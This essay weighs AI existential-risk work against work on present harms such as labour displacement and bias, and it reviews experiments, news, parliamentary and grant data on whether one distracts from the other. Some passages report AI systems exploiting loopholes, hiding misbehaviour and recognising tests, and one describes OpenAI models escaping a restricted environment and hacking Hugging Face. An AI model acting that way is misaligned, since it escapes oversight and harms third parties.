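Returns may also diminish at different rates in different fields. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that diminishing returns do not guarantee that a more neglected cause offers more at the margin. A small field might quickly exhaust its few good projects while a large one still has plenty. People may also have neglected a problem for a good reason, such as having no idea how to solve it.

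AI safety is becoming less neglected. If "a few thousand" people means 3,000, the field has grown tenfold since 2022, and with logarithmic returns, one more person adds about a tenth as much as before. Funding is growing too. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is more than doubling its donations in 2026. The argument for concentrating on existential risk could still hold if the danger now looks greater or easier to reduce, but it can no longer be based on 2022 staff numbers.

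### What specialists would give up

The same method gives specialists a reason to stay where they are. 80,000 Hours adds a factor for personal fit, because the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as a typical person. Suppose an alignment researcher is ten times as productive as a typical colleague but would be only average at labour policy. Even if a typical worker did five times as much good in labour policy as in alignment, she would do twice as much good by staying.

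A talented labour economist could use the same calculation to decide against working on alignment. Personal fit therefore supports a division of labour but doesn't show which problem matters more. It also matters less for donors, who can move money without retraining. Some specialists could contribute most by combining fields, because academics are especially likely to neglect topics at the intersection of two disciplines, according to 80,000 Hours. An economist who can measure whether automation weakens people's control over institutions might find very few others doing the same work.

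### A broad meaning of "safety" could hide a lack of progress

People worried about existential risk have another reason to want separate accounts. Suppose an AI company publishes ten measures of safety, one of which is how well it detects models that deceive their overseers. If the other nine improve by 20% and this one doesn't improve, the average still rises by 18%. The company could truthfully report that its products were safer even though it was no closer to preventing a loss of control. Managers might also prefer problems where they can show quick results.

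*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that AI safety research should cover all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including economic harm, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Present and future dangers often have a common cause. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in their training data.

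Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the worry that work on catastrophes would lose out. Under the broad meaning, such work would no longer get priority automatically, but it still would whenever it promised to reduce more harm, which they suspect is often not the case. They add that the narrow meaning can mislead too, because a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

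Their reply assumes that people would rank projects by how much harm they prevent. A field that did this would do well under almost any definition. The worry about dilution is that organisations instead choose what is easy, popular or profitable. Under either definition, a company could guard against that by publishing a separate budget and results for each problem.

### Speculation and the burden of proof

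Critics of existential-risk work often object to its evidence. Researchers have documented biased software and automated surveillance, whereas nobody has observed an AI takeover. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science" and wanted people to focus on today's problems. A *Nature* editorial that year contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks.

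In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers the editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100.

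Airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Christiano's estimate of a 4% risk of losing control within a year is 400,000 times higher. Even Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI will be easy to control, put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%, according to 80,000 Hours.

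The aviation figure comes from counting accidents over millions of flights, while the AI estimates are judgements. Price responds that risk managers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements, and that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large trials either. He concludes that setting the risk aside requires a much higher standard of proof than taking it seriously.

Applied without limit, his principle would lead to absurd demands. If acceptable risk shrank in proportion to the number of lives at stake, NASA's target of 1 in 100,000 for the seven people aboard *Challenger* would become about 1 in 114 trillion for eight billion people, and nobody could show that a technology was that safe. Philosophers call a related problem "Pascal's mugging," in which someone can justify almost any demand by describing a large enough disaster, because even tiny probabilities count. Price answers that the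 probability of an AI disaster is far from tiny. This is a good answer if the experts' estimates are roughly right, but critics dispute those estimates.

Governments also can't use Price's principle to decide how much to spend on a risk, because it is only a reason to keep watching one. Price wants one inclusive community to work on both short-term and long-term risks. He rejects the critics' dismissal of existential risk, but he doesn't support separate priorities.

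The charge of speculation has become less convincing since 2023, because there is now evidence for the early steps of the loss-of-control scenario. 80,000 Hours describes AI systems that knowingly exploit loopholes, try to hide misbehaviour and sometimes recognise that people are testing them. During one test, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted computer environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But there is still no substantial evidence of AI developing dangerous power-seeking tendencies without prompting, or systematically trying to undermine human control, and the final steps of the scenario remain predictions.

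### Finite attention and early warnings

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the most detailed case for putting present harms first in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They object to making extinction by AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the one-sentence statement of May 2023 proposed. However, they do not call such an extinction impossible, and they support some research on it.

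Critics compare the argument for prioritizing existential risk from AI to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite loss. Societies don't set priorities this way. An asteroid could end humanity, but governments spend relatively little on preventing an impact because one is so unlikely.

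This is a good objection to reasoning with infinities, but people can make the case for existential safety without them. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. 80,000 Hours also gives asteroids a low score, estimating that finding all the risky ones would reduce the risk of extinction by only 0.00001%. Both sides agree on how to treat asteroids but disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is anywhere near as unlikely.

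Richards and colleagues think an existential catastrophe from AI is very unlikely because AI depends on people for its energy, chips and data centres. Before an AI could do without us, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. They call such steps, along with autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, "checkpoints" that would show the danger was becoming real and give people a chance to intervene.

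Checkpoints are useful because they let others see what evidence would change the critics' minds. But a warning helps only if someone acts on it, and most steps towards an automated economy would be profitable. An AI that needed human workers might also keep them alive while taking control, as human rulers have done throughout history. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against the risk of sudden extinction than against the risk of permanent loss of control.

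*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) also questions the urgency of extinction risk. It argues that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement believed that existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. Their failure to do so is only weak evidence about what they believed. 80,000 Hours points out that a company may keep racing because it considers a rival's plans even more dangerous.

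Richards and colleagues argue that, because attention is limited, giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that the reverse is not true. They ask whether extra funding for research on AI and labour is really less important than extra work on existential risk. As an example from regulation, they say that restricting the open release of AI models might help to prevent an uncontrollable system, but could make AI less transparent and help large companies form monopolies.

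This seems partly right. Brauner and Chan also argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction threats. But if attention is limited, attention to either concern leaves less for the other, so a regulator who spends an hour on biased hiring has one less hour for loss of control. Whether the two concerns compete in practice is a separate, empirical question.

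### Who sets the agenda

Some critics would object to bundling even if there were enough money for everything. They worry that people who care mainly about future catastrophes will decide how to describe the harms that others are suffering now.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, presents the harshest version of this case. TESCREAL is an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. They argue that the drive to build human-level AI has roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups. We can't determine from an idea's history whether AI could escape human control, but that history could affect whether those groups trust a safety organisation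 to represent them.

Others worry about the word "safety". In a November 2023 speech, US Vice President Kamala Harris said governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to individuals to threats to humanity. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) acknowledges that many people welcomed her attention to current harms, but objects that the speech still tied policy to the goal of "safe AI".

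A safety team might reduce hiring software's error rate and consider the problem solved, but a rejected applicant may still want an explanation, an appeal and compensation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede much of this point. They write that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of reducing harm, and that accountability mainly serves justice for people AI has already harmed. Even their broad definition of safety would therefore leave out some of what the critics care about most.

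*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) observes that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that handled harm from current systems. This is a reason to watch how a company spends a broad safety budget. But Lazar and Nelson do not want two separate fields. They think only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the society that uses it, can limit both current and potential dangers.

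Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose separating two questions that these disputes often mix: how likely and harmful a particular risk is, and the political question of who benefits when people talk about it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, for example, called the extinction statement an attempt to interfere with regulation. She could be right or wrong about the signatories' motives whether or not the risk is real.

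Sætra and Danaher suggest evaluating the risks with a standard chart that plots each one by likelihood and impact. They tentatively put extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at very high likelihood and lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company, for instance, can prevent spills this year while planning to replace a business model that won't survive in the long run.

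The chart lets people disagree about one estimate at a time, but it doesn't show how to weigh likelihood against impact. It also won't satisfy people who see the choice of risks to chart as political. Sætra and Danaher accept this. They cite the linguist Emily Bender, who says that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and they expect at most limited cooperation on measures such as algorithm audits.

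### Spreading effort under uncertainty

Logarithmic returns also give a reason to fund both problems. A funder who controls the whole budget does best by splitting it in proportion to each problem's weight. If existential safety has a weight of 3, labour policy has a weight of 1, and the budget is $1.1 billion, the best split is $825 million for existential safety and $275 million for labour policy.

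A small donor faces a different choice. If labour policy already has $1 billion and existential safety has $100 million, the next dollar does 30 times as much good in existential safety. This donor and those who follow should therefore give everything to existential safety until it has three times as much money as labour policy. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says of what it calls the portfolio approach that a person can focus on only one or two problems at a time, but a large group should probably spread out over several.

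Diminishing returns are the reason to spread the money. Uncertainty about the facts doesn't by itself change the best split. A funder who thinks the weight of existential safety is equally likely to be 1 or 5 would split the money the same way as one who is sure it is 3, the average. Uncertainty does make it more valuable to fund research into which weight is right.

Uncertainty about values is harder to handle. Suppose a funder is 60% confident that future people count as much as people alive today, and 40% confident that today's worst-off come first. Averaging these views requires a common unit. If trillions of possible future people count under the first view, it could dominate the average even at 1% confidence. The funder could instead divide the budget 60 to 40 and spend each share according to the corresponding view. Neither view would then determine the whole budget, but part of the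 money would be badly spent by the standards of each.

### Which disagreements are about facts

More evidence could settle some of these disputes, while others would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts:

| Question | Fact or value | What could change people's minds |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is loss of control, and how soon? | Fact | Unprompted power-seeking by AI, or years of very capable AI without it |
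| How much would more research reduce the risk? | Fact | Safety methods that keep working as AI improves |
| Do future generations count as much as people alive today? | Value | Moral argument |
| Should the worst-off come first? | Value | Moral argument |
| How much evidence should people need before acting? | Both | Better estimates, and agreement on which mistake would be worse |
| Who should set the agenda? | Mostly value | Evidence on whom existing safety programmes help |

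Richards and colleagues disagree with existential-risk researchers mainly about facts. Under their own checkpoints, they would have to take existential risk more seriously if a company built a fully automated supply chain. Gebru and Torres would still object, because they also dispute the goals and authority of the people building AI.

### How short timelines change the sums

If dangerous AI arrives soon, some of the disagreement about values matters less. A 1% chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years would mean 80 million expected deaths, most of them among people alive today. Someone who gave no weight to future generations would still have a strong reason to prevent it.

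Short timelines also affect solvability. 80,000 Hours thinks powerful AI might arrive before 2030, which would leave little time for research that needs a decade. Doubling a field's budget doesn't double the number of experienced researchers within a year, so extra money may achieve less than the logarithmic formula implies. Moving an existing specialist to another problem also becomes a greater loss.

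Labour policy would still have value, however. Christiano put the risk of losing control at 15% over three years. Even if losing control made a labour policy useless, one that pays off after three years would keep 85% of its expected value. Rapid progress would also bring job losses forward. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* describes existential risks arising amid widespread automation, so rapid progress would make both problems larger.

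The order of work may then depend on which damage people can repair. Governments already know how to pay unemployment benefits and can increase them after layoffs begin. Nobody yet knows how to align an AI far more capable than people, and people couldn't try again after permanently losing control of one. If that danger is close, this favours spending the next dollar on alignment, unless the money is needed now to protect workers' bargaining power.

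## Whether attention to one risk draws attention from the other

Richards and colleagues assume that attention to extinction leaves less for present harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test it, but "attention" can mean several things. The distraction hypothesis has at least four versions:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction become less worried about present harms.
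- News space: stories about extinction replace stories about present harms.
- Legislative time: legislators who debate extinction spend fewer hours on present harms.
- Money: funders who pay for work on extinction give less to groups that work on present harms.

Evidence for or against one version of this claim doesn't settle the others. A person can become more worried about several risks at once, but a committee has a limited number of hearing dates, so a hearing on one risk can displace a hearing on another. Voters could stay just as worried about job loss while their legislature stopped discussing it.

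Few people complain that attention to present harms draws attention from extinction risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who leans towards the safety side, expected to find both communities accusing each other equally. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reports that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

Häggström describes two ways attention might work. In the first, AI's effects on society get a fixed amount of attention, so whatever one field gains the other loses. In the second, publicity for one field convinces people that the whole subject matters, and the other field gets some of the new attention. Suppose a parliament spends 10 more hours on existential risk. If its total time on AI stays the same, it spends 10 fewer hours on present harms. If the total grows by 15 hours, it spends five more on present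 harms, and the 15 hours come from subjects such as housing or transport.

Attention to present harms can rise even if debate about extinction draws some of it away. If debate on job loss grew from 20 hours to 25 but would have reached 30 without the extinction debate, the extinction debate reduced it by five hours. Most of the evidence shows only whether attention rose or fell, so experiments are especially valuable because they can estimate what it would have been otherwise.

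### Three experiments on public concern

The best experiments so far come from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online studies with 10,800 participants. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance.

| Study | Date | Participants | Main ratings |
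|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood and impact |

Each study had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, either AI's existential threats, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

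Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how likely those outcomes were within ten years (likelihood), and how much they would matter if they happened (impact). The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The increase was 0.31 on a ten-point scale in Study 3, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

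The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines would lower concern about immediate harms. These are the estimated changes, compared with the control group:

| Belief about immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, five-point scale | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Capability, ten-point scale | – | – | +0.14 (*p* = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, ten-point scale | – | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
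| Impact, ten-point scale | – | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and if all of them were false, three or four would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. They therefore adjusted the *p*-values upwards, and the table gives the adjusted values.

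Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one is clearly different from zero. The one negative estimate is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2. Its *p*-value of 0.051 just misses the 5% threshold, but that is almost the same evidence as 0.049, so the result deserves to be taken seriously. Study 3 didn't reproduce it. Its unadjusted figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42 but not a small one.

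Study 3 also did not repeat Study 2 exactly. Half of the participants in Study 2 lived in the UK, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The participants in Study 3 were American and rated every statement. British readers might have reacted differently, or the result in Study 2 might have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

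The experiments have several limits. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas a news reader may see hundreds over several months. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. The experiments measured attitudes, and no participant had to cut funding or hearings for one risk to address the other.

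Ratings can also miss competition between risks. Someone can rate both extinction and job loss nine out of ten, but would have to trade one off against the other when dividing an hour or a hundred dollars between them. The control group also read nothing, whereas a newspaper that prints a story on extinction leaves out some other story, perhaps one about biased hiring. The experiments measure how the extinction story affects readers but not what they lose by missing the other one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

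A much smaller survey tested the effect in both directions. Daniel Friedrich, a student on a 2023 course in AI governance, asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in different orders. Thinking about either problem first did not lower concern about the other, and people who began with safety gave more support to work on bias. People who worried about one problem also tended to worry somewhat more about the other (a correlation of 0.28). These results are tentative because the sample was small.

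### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Extinction became a prominent subject in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and the two public letters. If it distracted people, attention to present harms should have suffered soon afterwards. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for this in five places:

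- Policy: President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November did concentrate on extreme risks, which took up three of its four roundtables on risk.
- Search interest: Google searches for present harms, and for the people and organisations who work on them.
- Followers: prominent AI ethics researchers gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring as before.
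- Funding: AI ethics organisations continued to win large grants.
- Environmentalism: whether concern about climate change had distracted people from problems such as air pollution.

Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, but counts the summit as some evidence of crowding out. The evidence is weak because an international meeting might reasonably focus on dangers that no country can handle alone. The summit's organisers similarly said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and job losses.

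Grunewald used search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. The table shows the estimates for five of those topics, in standard deviations. An increase of 0.3 would move a topic from an average week to about the 62nd percentile.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of a one-unit rise in existential-risk searches | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
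|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a critic of existential-risk claims | +0.4 | −0.1 |

For ten of the 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, interest in extinction could easily have had no effect on searches. Among the other four, the estimated effect is positive for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and negative for copyright and AI ethics. Grunewald mentions only copyright as a topic that may have lost attention, but the range for AI ethics also lies just below zero. Searches for both copyright and AI ethics still rose strongly over the year. If the estimates are right, they would have risen even more without the interest in extinction.

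Those estimates rest on the strong assumption that nothing apart from general interest in AI affected searches for both extinction and the other topic. A single newspaper article that discussed both would violate it. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure of concern about AI, since people look it up for many other reasons. Grunewald calls the statistical evidence weak, and it can't support a firm conclusion either way.

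The grants are clearer evidence against the fear that funding would collapse immediately. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have started considering some of these before the spring. ChatGPT had also made every kind of AI work easier to fund.

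The comparison with environmentalism is less helpful. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet climate change gets far more international attention. Climate change may have drawn attention away from air pollution, but an expert whom Grunewald cites says that rich countries began to care about climate change only after they had brought air pollution under control, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution.

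Grunewald concludes that the dispute is unimportant, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would have no reason to argue about distraction. The argument holds for someone who thinks AI cannot cause extinction, since any attention to that risk would then be wasted. But a campaigner who takes both problems seriously still needs to know whether publicity for one will draw attention from the other.

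### News coverage and parliamentary debate

Existential risk gets less news coverage than complaints about it suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted coverage in 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Societal risks appeared in 50.6% of articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on another harm, coverage of other harms would have lost only about seven articles in every hundred. The six shares add up to 115%, so some articles covered more than one kind of risk. An article that discusses both extinction and job loss does not necessarily displace coverage of either.

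Article counts don't measure prominence, however, and one front-page story may reach more people than fifty short reports. Averages can also hide differences between audiences. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that left- and right-leaning US outlets gave similar shares of their coverage to misinformation, but that in one category of risk the right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction. Their readers may therefore have had a different picture of AI from other readers.

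*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified Swedish articles by whether they emphasised concrete risks in the near future or hypothetical and existential ones. Contrary to what critics feared, the emphasis on near-future risks grew from 2022 onwards, just as extinction was becoming a familiar subject.

Parliaments show a similar trend. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined speeches in 33 of them and found that AI's share of debate rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. The share of AI debate connected with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these figures shows that debate about AI and work tripled, from about 0.19% of all debate to 0.57%. The rest of the AI debate also grew, from about 0.87% to 1.13%, so work did not gain attention only by displacing other AI subjects.

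This fits the idea that total attention to AI is growing, but it doesn't prove that talk of extinction contributed to the growth. Members of parliament may have talked more about jobs simply because AI had begun to affect employment. The study also doesn't separate existential risk from other AI subjects, so it can't show whether parliaments that talked more about extinction talked less about jobs.

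In US state legislatures, concern about extinction may have drawn little attention away from near-term harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared committee reports on AI with research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the relevant research papers. AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human ones appeared in 48% of the papers but none of the reports. The committees therefore probably spent little time on that risk, though reports don't record everything that legislators discuss in private.

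### Why worries might reinforce each other

People on the safety side often reply that more worry about one AI risk usually brings more worry about others. Someone who learns of a new danger from AI rarely decides that its other dangers are smaller, and may trust AI companies less. Most of Hoes and Gilardi's estimates point this way, as does Friedrich's survey.

The argument allows for exceptions. A fixed budget forces a choice between the two kinds of risk, and some remedies for present systems would fail on more powerful ones, as Critch and Krueger warned. In politics, opponents can rebut the weakest of several warnings and claim to have rebutted them all. If voters find extinction far-fetched, for example, mentioning it might discredit a warning about fraud. Some safety advocates make the reverse complaint, that association with AI ethics made the word "safety" unwelcome to the US administration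 in 2025. In both cases the damage comes from guilt by association, which can happen even when attention isn't scarce.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, take the argument for distraction apart. They identify four ways in which talk of existential risk might hurt work on present harms:

| Proposed route | Their reply |
|---|---|
| It creates hype and attracts investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear |
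| It lets technology executives dominate policy debates | Executives already had money and influence, and many of those who warn of extinction are not executives |
| It lets companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands, and frightening people invites regulation |
| It leads politicians to legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

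These replies show that critics have not established the causal links, but the links may still exist. The California example also partly undermines the point it was meant to support, because a legislature that passes a bill on catastrophic risk has spent time on it even if the governor doesn't sign it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias and abuse from training data would help with present harms, but some accounts of existential risk imply that it would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

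The evidence has persuaded at least one prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a 2023 essay questioning the urgency of extinction risk. In 2025 he said he had been wrong to fear that attention to one risk would distract from the other, both in individual opinions and among the groups that lobby governments. In his view, the ethics and safety groups had often benefited from each other's work since the 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

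### The dispute in autumn 2026

The argument returned in September 2026, when far more people were paying attention to extinction risk. On 7 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) gives the post's view count as 159 million. A reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had 41 million views. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

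Four days after Coxon's post, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that blindly believing people who say AI could kill everyone means missing real risks such as economic or societal destabilisation. This is mainly a claim about public concern, and that version of the distraction argument has the best evidence against it. In the experiments, people who had just read about extinction still thought immediate harms were more likely.

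But Albergotti's warning is about people who believe without question, while the experiments measured the average reader. Someone convinced that everyone will die within five years might well lose interest in pension reform. A few such people would barely change the average, but they could matter a great deal if they ran a foundation or advised a minister. The September publicity was also much more intense than five headlines in a survey.

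In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of existential risk was a convenient way for executives to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever they believed. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had just joined calls to slow AI development. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

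The timing has other explanations. Coxon's resignation came that same week, and Newton connects the public's new readiness to listen with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and a general turn against AI. Lennard's article appeared a week after Coxon's post, too early to show whether opposition to data centres had weakened. She also acknowledges that AI companies' shares had fallen during the warnings, which is some evidence against a plan to attract investors.

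The fullest reply came in October from the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers three theories about why companies warn of extinction: to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from near-term harms, and to persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. He calls all three clearly false, for three main reasons:

- Independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.
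- The leaders of AI companies held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology.
- As corporate strategies, the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear. Alexander also points to people who gave up money to express it, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Such evidence reveals less about when companies choose to speak, because an executive can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer to discuss it during a week of bad news about data centres.

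Alexander and Lennard are partly arguing about different things. He defends the motives behind the warnings, and she says her argument doesn't depend on motives. A warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it displaces other news. In 2023, Sætra and Danaher had recommended keeping questions of motive and effect separate. No one in the autumn exchange measured whether legislators or funders neglected present harms.

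### How researchers could test legislatures and funders

The September surge would make a useful natural experiment because its date is known and few legislators could have planned for it. But the Hugging Face attack probably made politicians more interested in several AI risks at once, so simply comparing debates before and after the surge would mislead. Researchers would need to compare legislatures that heard a lot about extinction that month with similar ones that heard less.

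News events unrelated to AI could provide the comparison. In a country where an election or a flood filled the news in the second week of September, people would have heard less about Coxon. Suppose debate on present AI harms rose from 20 hours to 24 in countries with heavy coverage of Coxon's post, and from 20 to 27 in countries with light coverage. The estimated effect would be (24 − 20) − (27 − 20), or a loss of three hours, even though debate increased in both groups. The calculation works only if the two groups followed similar trends before September and the election or flood did not itself change how much time they had to debate AI.

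Researchers could build on the records of the 33 parliaments, but they would have to classify each AI speech as about existential risk, present harms or both. They would also need many speeches, because AI and work takes up 0.57% of debate. In a parliament, 1,000 speeches would include about six on the topic, too few to detect a modest change. Committee calendars might reveal more, since they show which hearings a committee postponed to make room for a new one.

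Researchers could use the timing of foundation board meetings to test for displacement in funding. Many foundations decide on applications months after receiving them, so researchers could take applications submitted before 7 September and compare the boards that voted just before that date with those that voted just after. If the later boards were less likely to approve work on bias or job loss, and no such drop had occurred in earlier Septembers, that would be good evidence of displacement. This comparison would miss slower effects, such as a foundation closing its AI ethics programme two years later, so researchers would also have to follow the same donors' total giving over several years.

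A foundation could get a cleaner answer by randomly assigning some staff to read a briefing on extinction, and the rest to read one on an unrelated subject, before they divide real money among causes. The options would have to include causes outside AI. If staff could fund only existential safety or work on present AI harms, every extra dollar for one would come from the other, so the design itself would produce the displacement.

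## Political coalitions and measures that serve both concerns

A legislator worried about biased hiring and one worried about extinction may compete for hearing dates but still vote for the same bill. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that researchers with these two concerns cooperate by choosing a few policies both groups want and leaving their deeper disagreements unresolved.

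### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases in which people accept the same outcome without agreeing on why it is right. Judges, for example, often agree on who should win a case while holding different theories of justice. Similarly, one legislator could support outside testing of AI because hiring software rejects qualified women, and another because a future model might deceive its developers.

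Stix and Maas accept that such agreements can be brittle, may be only a stopgap, and can rest on principles too vague to guide anyone.

Suppose that 30 of 100 legislators care mainly about present harms and 25 care mainly about catastrophe. Neither group can pass a law alone, but together they have 55 votes. They could pass a single measure that helps with both problems, or a package with a separate measure for each. A package is easier to break up, because an opponent can offer one group its own measure in return for dropping the other group's, which isn't possible with a single measure.

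### Four shared measures and two narrower ones

Campaigners often propose audits, liability, incident reporting and human oversight as shared measures. Wage insurance and a ban on superintelligence are aimed at only one of the two concerns:

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Can show that hiring software rejects qualified women | Can show that a model helps to design weapons or resists shutdown |
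| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Rewards caution, but only up to what a company can pay |
| Incident reporting | Can show that many people suffered the same harm | Can reveal near misses before a disaster |
| Human oversight | Lets a recruiter overrule a bad ranking | Lets an engineer stop an AI agent |
| Wage insurance | Replaces part of a displaced worker's lost pay | Little, unless hardship would have weakened institutions |
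| Ban on superintelligence | Little effect on today's software | Prevents the most dangerous systems, if governments can enforce it |

Red teaming is a form of audit in which testers attack a model to find its faults. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) points out that red teaming can reveal abusive output as well as how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, how easily people can manipulate it, and how much dangerous information it contains. Both uses need an inspector with access to the model and the power to delay its release. They also need different tests, because comparing the software's scores for men and women would not show whether a model hides its aims.

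Liability works much better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. Suppose an AI company worth $20 billion is considering a precaution that costs $50 million:

1. If the precaution removes a 10% chance of $1 billion in damage, it saves the company $100 million in expected compensation. The company should pay for it.
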